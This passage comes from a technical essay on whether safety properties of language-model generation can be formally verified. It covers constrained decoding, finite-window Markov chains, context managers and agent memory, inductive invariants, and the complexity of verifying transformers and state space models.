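| xgrammar 0.1.32 | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |
| dotjson 0.0.49 | 403 | 0 | 0 |

False acceptances break the soundness proof, while false rejections keep the output valid but block legitimate text. The counts are for individual tokens, so one ignored constraint can add thousands. The comparison comes from .txt, which makes dotjson. Picard excluded more than 3 million disagreements per engine as intentional departures from the standard. Errors that all three engines share do not appear, so dotjson's zeros do not prove that its masks are exact.

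The first *ChopChop* lemma suggests running an ordinary JSON validator on every finished output as a simple safeguard. The user then has to trust only the validator, but the model has to start again whenever an output fails.

Someone who uses a model over the internet also has to trust the provider to apply the mask. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that the provider can send with each answer. The proof covers the mask at every step, and a mask with one wrong entry would pass the check with probability below 2⁻¹⁸⁶. The method requires a finite automaton with at most 128 states, so it cannot handle brackets nested to unlimited depth.

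## Whether the loop is really unbounded

Both the soundness proof for constrained decoding and the undecidability argument cover runs of any length, but only the undecidability argument needs unlimited memory. A deployed model's memory is limited because it reads at most one window of text at a time and calculates with a fixed number of bits. If its loop can pass through only finitely many contexts, a verifier could in principle check them all, and the halting problem would no longer rule out verification. How much this helps depends on the number of contexts and on what the surrounding software does with text that no longer fits in the window.

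### Generation as a finite Markov chain

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens as a Markov chain whose states are all token sequences of up to K tokens. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, deletes the oldest. The sequence never gets shorter, so the chain eventually reaches the sequences of exactly K tokens and stays among them.

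The number of states is T + T² + … + T^K, and almost all of it comes from the last term. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, that term is

100,000^128,000 = (10⁵)^128,000 = 10^640,000

Some current windows are much larger. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, which allows about 10^5,250,000 contexts with the same vocabulary size.

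For a very small model, one can write out the whole chain. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with a window of three on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones. The model has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, so they ran it on each one and recorded the probabilities of the next digit. Any question about the model can then be answered by calculation from this 14-row table, including how many steps it takes for the probability of each context to stop depending on the prompt. This took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 steps at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not happened after a million steps. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the same table would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries.

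Under plain random sampling, the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps. If generation never stops, it will therefore visit every full window with probability one, including those that contain the forbidden phone number.

### Little memory, enormous time

Under greedy decoding, a verifier can run the loop until it stops or repeats, the same test as for a Lag system of constant length. The verifier only needs to count steps, because once the count exceeds the number of contexts, some context must have occurred twice. If the forbidden token has not appeared by then, it never will. Under random sampling, the verifier can instead compute the exact probability of reaching a bad context by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per context.

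The greedy procedure needs little memory, but no computer will ever take the 10^640,000 steps it may need. The verifier only has to store the current context, the intermediate values of one forward pass, and a step counter, whose 640,001 digits fit in less than 300 kilobytes.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, show that memory is the right measure of what a transformer with a window can do. They keep the number of parameters and the precision constant and let only the window grow with the input length n. For any window length s(n) that is at least n, they prove that

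WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n), however many tokens it generates before answering. The right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). If the window grows as a fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

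One half of the proof is easy, because a Turing machine can keep the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and compute each forward pass in a similar amount of space. For the other half, Li and Wang use a Post machine, which is a finite automaton with a queue. At each step, it reads and removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A full window behaves the same way, since the oldest token drops out when a new one is added.

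Their transformer has a single layer with one attention head. Each token stores a symbol together with the machine's current state. The positional encoding marks the oldest and newest tokens in the window, so the head can fetch the symbol from the oldest token. The newest token supplies the state. The feed-forward network then looks up the next token in the machine's rule table. For a longer window, only the positional encoding changes, according to an explicit formula. The construction uses hard attention and leaves out layer normalization, which Li and Wang expect they could add with some extra work.

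A binary counter shows how long such a loop can run. Suppose the window holds a marker # and some binary digits, lowest digit first, and each token also stores a carry of 0 or 1. When the oldest token is #, the model appends # with a carry of 1. When the oldest token is a digit, the model adds the carry from the newest token to it, appends the resulting digit and stores the new carry. Starting from # 0 0 0, one round looks like this:

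```
#000  →  000#  →  00#1  →  0#10  →  #100
```

The number in the window has gone from 0 to 1. Generation is set to stop when # reaches the front while the carry is still 1, which means the number has overflowed. With three digits, this happens after eight rounds, or 32 tokens. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the same rule generates more than 10^38,536 tokens before it stops.

The proof that the loop terminates is short, although nobody could find this out by running it. The number rises by 1 in every round until it overflows, so the distance to the overflow is a variant, like the larger of the two numbers in Euclid's loop. This argument hardly relies on finiteness.

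In general, a finite window replaces an undecidable question with one that is decidable but very hard. Suppose a verifier could decide, for every transformer of this kind and every prompt, whether the token "yes" ever appears. By Li and Wang's theorem, it could then solve every problem in PSPACE. The counting procedure shows that the question is no harder than that, so it is PSPACE-complete if the length of the window counts toward the size of the input.

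PSPACE-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and engineers regularly use model checkers on problems of this kind. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is also a finite-state machine, and its number of possible states has more than 38 billion digits. People who verify its programs usually treat the memory as unlimited, because an invariant that doesn't depend on the limit tends to be simpler than an argument that does.

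### The model, the decoding rule and the context manager

Text longer than the window needs some further procedure to decide what the model reads. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that this procedure, the context manager, affects computing power more than the transformer does. They define a fixed system as a triple (T, D, C), where T is a trained transformer with a fixed window and precision, D is a deterministic decoding rule, and C is the context manager. C keeps a record r, which can be longer than the window:

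```
r := input
repeat until C stops:
    w := the part of r that C places in the window
    token := D(T(w))
    r := C's new record, given r and token
```

Most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete do not describe a system with a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision. The constructions of Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Qiu and colleagues all let both grow with the text. Cui and colleagues compare such a construction to a family of Boolean circuits, none of which is a universal computer by itself.

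They put Li and Wang's result in the same category because its window also grows. The objection is weaker here because Li and Wang extend the window by a formula and leave the other parameters alone, which is like giving a Turing machine more tape without changing its rules. But a deployed model has only one window, so the question of what happens beyond it remains.

When the window is nearly full, the manager often adds an instruction to summarize, and the model's summary replaces the text it covers. Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine with a constant amount of memory can simulate such a system, so the system can recognize only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. It can't, for example, decide for inputs of every length whether the text before a # is identical to the text after it. By the time the system reaches the #, all it has kept of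 the first half is in the window. If the halves are long enough, there are more possible first halves than possible window contents, so two different first halves must leave the same contents behind. The system will then give the same answer for both, even when the second half matches only one of them.

Another manager treats the record as a queue, like a Lag system that appends one symbol per step. Even with a two-token window, this gives the system exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input length. In this sense, it is more powerful than a system that summarizes with a million-token window.

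Cui and colleagues call this a sliding window, but unlike in Zekri and colleagues' chain, the manager stores the text outside the window and eventually brings it back to the front. A system that keeps only the latest N tokens loses the rest for good, so it remains a finite automaton. A queue that can gain two tokens in a step makes the system Turing-complete, as in the full Lag-system construction.

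External memory has the same effect. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) restates an earlier result in which a Turing machine's tape is stored in numbered blocks outside the context window. At each step, the system fetches the block under the machine's head, applies one rule and writes the block back. The proof requires retrieval by exact address, which approximate search by meaning does not provide. If the system has a tool that runs arbitrary programs, the result is trivial, because the system is then Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Cui and colleagues exclude managers with such tools from their analysis for this reason.

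Another level lies between summaries and queues. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) studies agents that split a task into sub-tasks, work on one at a time and pass a short result back to the parent task. If each task can have only a limited number of sub-tasks, the agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, with the unfinished parent tasks on its stack. The paper puts ReAct, a widely used method that alternates reasoning with tool calls, in this class. Letting the agent look up its own past work restores Turing-completeness, but only if its queries can draw on an unlimited set of references, so queries that depend only on the current window are not enough.

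These distinctions matter for verification because standard results establish what is decidable for each type of machine. The table covers the question of whether the system ever outputs a certain token under deterministic decoding.

| What happens to text outside the window | Equivalent machine | For one given input | For all inputs of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager deletes or summarizes it | Finite automaton | Decidable | Decidable |
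| Parent tasks wait on a stack | Pushdown automaton | Decidable | Decidable |
| It returns through a queue of constant length | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | Decidable | Undecidable |
| The agent can read and rewrite it in unlimited storage | Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

An agent with a stack has unlimited memory, yet its safety is decidable, so an unbounded loop does not by itself rule out a general method. If the agent has a queue instead, a verifier can settle any single input by waiting for a repetition, but no algorithm can decide for every such system whether all inputs are safe. In the first two rows, decidability is of little practical use if the automaton has 10^640,000 states.

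### Fixed precision without a window limit

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that can read text of any length but rounds every number to a fixed number of decimal places, q. The paper proves that this transformer cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length.

Sums of the form 1 + 1 + 1 + … show why. The model represents the distance between two tokens by rotation angles, which repeat after a certain number of positions once they are rounded. In each attention head, softmax adds up a quantity for every position the head can attend to. When more than 10^(2q) positions contribute the same positive amount, the total exceeds the largest number allowed, and all of the head's attention weights become zero. Beyond some length, the model therefore produces the same output for two sums with different numbers of ones.

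Even with three decimal places, the proof requires a text with more than a million matching positions, and it depends on a particular rule for handling overflow. It refutes a claim about a single transformer and unlimited text, but it doesn't show where a real model will fail.

Qiao and colleagues also consider unlimited precision. After n tokens, changing one earlier token can move the model's scores by at most a constant times

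(ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers. This shrinks toward zero, so on long enough texts the model cannot keep a fixed lead for the correct token whenever the answer depends on a single earlier token. Greedy decoding needs only a tiny lead, however, so the theorem does not contradict the proofs of Turing-completeness with softmax attention. For 12 layers, the expression falls below 1 only after about 5 × 10^17 tokens.

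After adding a memory and a few simple tools, they prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent that computes the same results, which agrees with the positive result of Cui and colleagues. One call to a transformer determines whether to continue, another works out the next machine step, and a tool writes the result to memory. Unlike a system as Cui and colleagues define it, this agent has no fixed window, because the transformer that determines whether to continue reads the whole memory in every cycle.

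To test the idea, the team gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Each model either answered in one response or worked as an agent, choosing and calculating one operation per call while a tool replaced that operation with its result. At 30 operators, the agents were ahead by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, they sometimes did no better or even worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake. All of these expressions fit easily in a context window, so the experiment measures reliability, not the limits in the theorems.

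The agent's loop has the same structure as Euclid's. A correct cycle preserves the value of the expression in memory (the invariant) and removes one operator, so the number of operators is a variant. But the proof does not guarantee that the model performs each cycle correctly. As an agent, GLM-4.5-Air still got 126 expressions wrong by choosing the wrong operator or miscalculating, compared with 341 mathematical failures when it answered in one response. It also got 90 wrong through truncated or badly formatted output, up from 11.

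### Agents that compact their context and write files

Within a single request, generation on a commercial service is a bounded loop. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for current Claude models, with up to 128,000 output tokens per request. If the text reaches the end of the window, generation stops and the response includes the reason.

Agents get past this limit through compaction, which means the system summarizes earlier parts of the conversation and continues. This is the summarizing manager that Cui and colleagues describe. An agent that relied only on compaction would still be a finite automaton, even if it ran for months.

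Many agents, however, also write files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Each session of Claude Code, a coding agent, starts with a fresh window and loads instructions and notes from earlier work. Such files serve as the external memory in the theorems, and an agent that can run programs also has a Turing-complete tool. With unlimited storage, either the files or the tool would put the agent in the last row of the table. A storage quota makes the system finite again, but with far more states than the window alone allows.

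The context manager can be a configuration setting. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its Inspect framework, describes several interchangeable strategies. An agent can summarize the history, trim it, remove items such as tool results, or use the provider's own method. Changing this setting changes the transition system even though the model stays the same, so a proof for one setting does not carry over to another.

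Settings also differ in how well a verifier can describe the state. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries earlier context forward. People are not meant to interpret it, so an outside verifier can't state a condition on its contents. Files are easier to verify, because a program can check after every write that a ledger still balances or that a list of permitted recipients has not changed. A program has to do this checking, because writing a rule in Claude's memory files does not make it an invariant. According to Anthropic, Claude treats the instructions in those files as context, not as enforced configuration.

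## Whether a useful invariant can be stated for a transformer

The known invariants for generated text come from a mask or an outer program rather than from a released model's weights. The obstacles to deriving them from the weights lie in the decoding rule and the network's internal state, not in undecidability, since a finite window makes every question about a model decidable in principle.

### Under plain sampling, every text is reachable

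Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so under plain random sampling any token can follow any context. Suppose a set of contexts I is an inductive invariant that contains the prompt p. Every step must stay inside I, so the set must also contain p followed by any one token, then p followed by any two tokens, and so on for every continuation of p. The invariant can therefore only guarantee conditions that all continuations of p satisfy, such as "the text begins with p", and cannot restrict what the model writes after p.

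This holds in exact arithmetic. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) points out that with a fixed number of bits per value, softmax can output only a limited number of nonzero entries. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−104) already rounds to zero, so a token's probability is exactly zero if its score is more than about 104τ below the highest one, where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of about 10 is enough. A proof could use this rounding, but would have to show that the gap exists in every context the invariant allows.

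A useful invariant requires changing either the decoding rule or the claim. A mask removes the forbidden token regardless of its score. Under greedy decoding or top-k sampling, the network's scores determine which tokens remain, so the proof must show that the forbidden token is never among them. Another option is to keep plain sampling and change the claim to a bound on the probability of a violation, as BEAVER does for finite answers and learned barrier functions do for longer runs.

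### Internal vectors without a designed meaning

Greedy decoding without a mask is the simplest case in which the proof depends on the network. In Euclid's loop, a programmer decided what r and x stand for, and the invariant is a statement about those meanings. The 768 numbers at each position of GPT-2-small have no assigned meanings, because training adjusted the weights until the model predicted text well. "The text contains no phone number" is a condition on text, and no specification translates it into a region of vectors.

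Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such meanings after training, usually by observing the network on individual inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one earlier finding, that two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2-small detect repeated words, holds in a small region around each input. They took 60 sentences with a repeated name and let every number in the input vectors shift by up to ε. With ε = 0.0005, they proved that one head's most-attended position stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. With ε = 0.002, the proof failed for both heads in every sentence. An invariant that relied on the label "repeated-word detector" would need such a proof, although a failed proof doesn't show that the head changes its behavior.

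Another approach describes the vectors using a larger set of features, each supposed to represent one concept. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies bounds for sets of 24,576 such features in GPT-2 that hold as earlier words in the sentence vary. Verification took a median of about 1.4 minutes for each sentence and block of the network.

Another option is to build a component with a known meaning into the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the mechanism that closes quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size with a short symbolic program, then proves that the resulting circuit behaves like the program on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proof does not cover GPT-2 itself or any prompt outside the list.

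### A state that forgets nothing

Even states without labels would help a verifier if different histories often led to the same one. Euclid's loop reaches the pair (6, 12) from both (18, 12) and (6, 18). It continues the same way in either case, so a verifier needs to consider that pair only once. If different contexts regularly led a transformer to the same internal vectors, a verifier could merge them too, and the number of states might become manageable.

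*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trained transformer is injective with probability one, meaning that different contexts always give different final-layer vectors at the last token. The model computes the next token's scores from that vector. The theorem covers all contexts that fit in the window. It assumes smooth components, a finite window, exact arithmetic, random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps.

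The proof considers two different contexts and the squared distance between their vectors, as a function of the weights:

1. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the two contexts. For example, an attention head can look only at the first position where they differ.
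3. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into one without. Training therefore doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set, except with probability zero.
4. The window allows only finitely many pairs of contexts, and a finite number of sets of measure zero still has measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two identical. Storing the weights with 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the vectors at every position of one layer, in 28 seconds on average for GPT-2-small.

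*Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result. Only one sequence of internal states is compatible with the tokens a transformer has produced, unless there is a system prompt that the observer cannot see. The visible text and the internal state therefore contain the same information, so a verifier who describes contexts by internal state instead of text still has the same enormous set to cover and can't merge any two contexts exactly.

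The theorem has limits on real hardware. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take about 10^19,728 values, far fewer than the 10^640,000 contexts that fit in a window of 128,000 tokens. Many contexts must therefore share a last vector, although their key-value caches can still differ. Random tests are very unlikely to find such pairs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) rounded the vectors themselves, not just the weights, and still found no collisions at 8 bits and only a small number at 4 bits. These collisions are of little use to a verifier, because rounding merges contexts regardless of their meaning.

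An invariant doesn't need identical states. "x is even" puts 2 and 4 in the same set although they are different numbers. An invariant for a transformer can likewise group contexts whose vectors differ, as long as the model never picks a token that leads out of the group. Injectivity means only that each grouping needs a proof that the differences between its vectors never lead the model to pick such a token.

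### The question behind one inductive step

Let the candidate invariant I be a regular set of contexts, so that a finite automaton can check membership. Under greedy decoding, I fails to be inductive exactly if there are a context c and a token w such that:

- c is in I,
- c followed by w is not in I, and
- w has the highest score after c.

The first two conditions concern only the automaton, but the third concerns the network. Checking the step is therefore a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any input from a certain set makes the transformer give a certain output.

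For the phone number, the query is whether the model's top choice is the last digit after any clean context that ends one digit short of the number. For a capable model, such a context almost certainly exists, because a user could spell the number out in words and ask for it in digits. The candidate invariant must be strengthened to exclude every such context, but it must still include every prompt that users may send.

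A very small transformer shows what a successful proof looks like. Its vocabulary is a, b and x, and it must never print x. One attention head attends equally to all positions and so computes f, the share of a's in the context. The model also reads the last token directly. The scores are

z_a = 1 if the last token is b, and 0 otherwise

z_b = 1 if the last token is a, and 0 otherwise

z_x = 2f − 0.5

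From the prompt "b", greedy decoding proceeds as follows.

| Context | f | z_a | z_b | z_x | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | a |
| ba | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | b |
| bab | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | a |
| baba | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | b |

The obvious candidate invariant is "the text contains no x". The query returns a counterexample, "aa", where f is 1, so x scores 1.5 and b scores only 1. The model never generates "aa" from this prompt, but the candidate allows it because "aa" contains no x.

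A stronger candidate is "the text alternates between b and a, starting with b". In any such text, at most half of the tokens are a's, so f is at most 1/2 and x scores at most 0.5. Whichever of a and b is not the last token scores 1, and the other scores 0. Greedy decoding therefore adds the letter that continues the alternation, so the candidate is inductive. Since the prompt satisfies the candidate and no text containing x does, the model never prints x, however long it runs.

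Even here, the decoding rule affects the output probabilities. At a temperature of 1, plain sampling would print x after "ba" with probability 0.31. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would keep only b and x, raising that probability to 0.38.

The proof works because a single number, f, summarizes the whole text, and the bound on f holds at every length. The invariant was easy to find because we chose the weights. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads whose weights depend on the content of the text, and most of them take the outputs of earlier heads as input. Nobody knows a short list of quantities that would serve the same purpose as f for a property anyone cares about.

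### Checking a candidate and finding one

Whether an algorithm can answer the query depends on assumptions about the model. Li and Cotterell study transformers that read text of any length with soft attention, a fixed number of bits per value and no positional encoding. Each position attends only to earlier ones. They prove that these transformers recognize exactly the languages of partially ordered automata, which are finite automata that never return to a state they have left. In their experiments, trained transformers made no errors on longer texts for every language in this class, but did make errors for languages outside it.

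For such a model, the contexts after which greedy decoding picks a given token form a regular set. All three conditions of the query are then regular, so a standard algorithm can determine whether any context meets them all. An algorithm can also compute the set of contexts that the model can reach from a regular set of prompts. This set is the strongest invariant, so finding an invariant is also decidable, though the automaton may be far too large to build.

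If a transformer's numerical precision can grow with the length of its context, even a question about a single step can be undecidable. One forward pass can then check whether the context is a complete and correct record of a Turing machine's run until it halts. The model accepts some context exactly when the machine halts, so deciding whether such a context exists would mean solving the halting problem.

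The Lag-system loop lies between these cases. Its string can grow without limit, but the model receives only two symbols per call. To check a candidate invariant that is a regular set of strings, a verifier tests whether any of the 2,027 rules can turn a string in the set into one outside it, which is routine work with automata.

Whether such a loop has a regular invariant that excludes halting is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm E could always decide this. We could then write a program P that builds a loop which runs P itself, halts if P returns 0, and repeats a fixed cycle forever if P returns 1. P applies E to this loop and returns 0 if E outputs "an invariant exists" and 1 if E outputs "none exists". If P returns 0, the loop halts, so no invariant can exclude halting. If P returns 1, the loop passes through only finitely many strings, and these form a regular invariant that excludes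 halting. E is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

| Loop under greedy decoding | Checking a regular candidate | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision, as in Li and Cotterell's model | Decidable | Decidable |
| Short calls around a queue that can grow | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Precision that grows with the text | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the middle row, a search can still try every finite automaton in order of size, and it will succeed if an invariant exists, but there is no general way to tell when to give up. An automaton extracted from the model might be a better source of candidates. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* attempts this for a restricted kind of transformer.

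### What verifiers can prove about a single pass

Existing tools for transformers verify narrower properties, mostly robustness. They let the numbers that represent one input vary within a small region, bound every intermediate value layer by layer, and try to prove that the highest-scoring output stays the same. As with recurrent networks, a failed proof may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

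Attention makes tight bounds difficult because it multiplies two varying quantities, a query q and a key k. If both lie between 0 and 1, tools that use linear bounds can use either q or k as an upper bound on the product qk. For q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so q is a nearly exact bound and k is far too high. If we swap the values, k is the better bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two bounds in a proportion that an optimizer chooses separately for each product.

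The tests covered sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each test allowed the vector for one word in the sentence to vary. On the six-layer models, the region that could be proved robust was up to 3.6 times as wide as with the earlier method. But the new method took longer. On one of the two datasets, it averaged 974 seconds per sentence for a six-layer model, compared with 11 for the earlier method.

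Longer inputs weaken the proofs. Softmax turns the attention scores into weights, and *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes its exact worst case when a verifier knows only an interval for each score. In the worst case, every score is at one end of its interval. This leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens, but after sorting the tokens by their effect on the result, the verifier needs to check only K + 1. On randomly generated attention problems, the method certified 18 percent of cases with 4 tokens, 5 percent with 8, fewer than 1 percent with 16, and none with 32 to 128. The softmax bound is already the tightest that the intervals alone allow, so improving it requires information about how the scores vary together.

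According to Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, when the query and the other tokens all vary within continuous ranges. An efficient algorithm exists if the query stays fixed, or if each token can change only to one of a list of alternatives. The second case is encouraging for text, which changes by whole tokens, but it covers one head at a time, and in a full model the input to a later head depends on all the tokens at once. Ataei tested a certificate for continuous changes on every head of GPT-2-small and found it typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bounds.

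Zhang and colleagues have extended verification to all of GPT-2-small (124 million parameters), but they allow only tiny changes. By their calibration, a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region they check contains no other text. Beyond the first layer, their results also depend on an error term that they estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but such an estimate is weaker than a proof. On GPT-2-medium (355 million parameters), they certified 41 percent of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 91 percent. Each input took about 45 minutes.

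The field's annual competition shows a similar pattern for general-purpose tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters among the benchmarks, but the dedicated transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. In that benchmark, every pixel may change by 1/255 of its range. The only benchmark on sentences uses a network with about 4,000 parameters and no attention.

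None of the scored benchmarks involves generating text. The closest they come to an inductive step is in proofs about controllers, where a network's output affects its next input. The controllers in one set take 2 to 6 numbers as input and have at most about 4,000 parameters. The corresponding query for a language model would have to cover whole sets of texts, with every choice of words and every length up to the context window.

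## Whether a fixed-size state makes proofs easier

Checking one step of a candidate invariant means deciding whether any permitted input can make the network give a certain output, which is a satisfiability problem. A transformer's input is a context of any length, while a state space model condenses the context into a fixed number of memory entries. This makes the problem easier in the worst case, provided that each entry also has a fixed number of bits. But the gain can disappear if the state space model has to do everything the transformer did.

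### The satisfiability problem for both architectures

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole text and then accept or reject it. To prove, for example, that such a model accepts only texts in which a value directly follows every key, one asks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule. Alsmann and Lange asked the same question about state space models. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) presents a harder case for transformers with fixed precision. The table compares transformers with state space models that have diagonal gates, as Mamba does.

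| Assumption | Transformers | State space models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |
| Constant precision, any length | In NEXPTIME for some designs, EXPSPACE-complete for others | PSPACE-complete |

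A limit of one million tokens adds a million symbols to the size of the problem if n is written in unary, but only 20 if n is written in binary. The same amount of work is therefore much larger relative to the problem's size when n is in binary.

The unary row best fits a deployed model with a context window, and in that row verification has the same complexity for both architectures. In this setting, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that finding an input of limited length that produces a given output is NP-complete even for transformers with only two layers and one attention head per layer.

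The fixed-size state helps in the last row. A model with L layers, d memory entries per layer and b bits per entry has at most 2^(Ldb) possible memories. If the same memory occurs twice while the model reads an accepted text, the model will still accept the text with the tokens in between removed. Alsmann and Lange use this argument to show that the shortest accepted text has at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens. A verifier can guess such a text one token at a time, storing only the current memory and a step counter.

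A transformer needs the earlier text to process the next token, so a verifier that searches this way may have to store an exponentially long text.

A search that needs little storage can still be slow. A memory of 4,096 entries of 16 bits each fits in 8 kilobytes but has about 10^19,728 possible values.

### Why the number of bits matters

With unlimited precision, a single memory entry can store an unlimited amount of information. Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability with a Minsky machine, which has a finite set of rules and two counters that it can increase by 1, decrease by 1, or test for zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it reaches its final state.

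For each machine, they build a state space model that accepts a text exactly if the text is a correct record of a run that ends in the final state. Each token names an action and the state it leads to. The model has three layers:

1. The first layer adds up the additions and subtractions for each counter, so its memory contains the counter values after every token.
2. The second layer recovers the machine's previous state, which the model needs to check a move. It stores each bit x_t of the state with the update h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t. The fractional part of h_t is at least 1/4 if the previous bit was 1, and at most 1/12 if it was 0. A small network reads off the bit and checks that the rules allow the move. It also checks that no counter is negative and that every successful zero test really found a zero.
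3. The third layer counts errors. The model accepts if there are none and the last state is the final one.

Suppose a record lists the actions "add, add, subtract, test for zero", all on the first counter. The counter's values after each action are 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the zero test is wrong and the model rejects the record.

The model accepts some text if and only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that solved the satisfiability problem could therefore also decide whether a Minsky machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. No counter can exceed n after n tokens, so the construction needs only about log n bits per entry. The result therefore also holds at logarithmic precision.

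Sälzer and colleagues proved the corresponding result for transformers with hard attention but left the question open for ordinary softmax attention. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) then proved undecidability for transformers with two softmax layers and no information about token positions.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, extended the result to C-RASP, a simple language for programs that count tokens and compare the counts. These programs match transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. The proof writes equations as texts. For x · y = z, one accepted text is

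```
xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y
```

The letter x occurs 3 times, y twice and z 6 times, so the text represents 3 · 2 = 6. The capitals only help the program check, by counting, that all the blocks have the same length. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts any text.

### Fixed precision and the most recent match

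For transformers that compute with a constant number of bits, the difficulty depends on which tokens attention can pick out. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is in NEXPTIME if the position encoding repeats after a fixed number of tokens. With arbitrary encodings, it is NEXPTIME-hard.

Yang and colleagues consider softmax transformers that also round inside attention. If such a model accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so a verifier can again guess a text and check it within NEXPTIME. Even the shortest accepted text can be exponentially long, because a single layer with p bits of precision can require at least 2^p occurrences of the letter a. A 16-bit model, for example, might reject every text shorter than 65,536 tokens and accept a longer one.

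Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers whose hard attention picks the single earlier position with the highest score, or the most recent one if several tie. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. If ties go to the earliest position instead, the complexity of the first problem drops to NEXPTIME.

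Trained language models match neither idealization. They use softmax with rounding, but most also have position encodings that help them favor recent tokens.

### Counting to a doubly exponential number

A transformer that can find the most recent match can check a counter far larger than itself. Imagine a table in which each row contains one binary number, lowest digit first. Every cell has an address, written before the colon, and one digit of the number after it:

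```
row 1     00:0  01:0  10:0  11:0
row 2     00:1  01:0  10:0  11:0
row 3     00:0  01:1  10:0  11:0
...
row 16    00:1  01:1  10:1  11:1
```

The input lists these cells in one long line. For each cell, the transformer looks up two earlier ones:

1. It finds the previous cell and checks that the address has gone up by 1, or has returned to 00 after 11.
2. It finds the most recent cell with the same address, which is the cell directly above. From that cell's digit and a carry that each cell passes to the next, it checks that the new row is the old number plus 1.

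The transformer accepts only if the first row is all zeros and the last is all ones.

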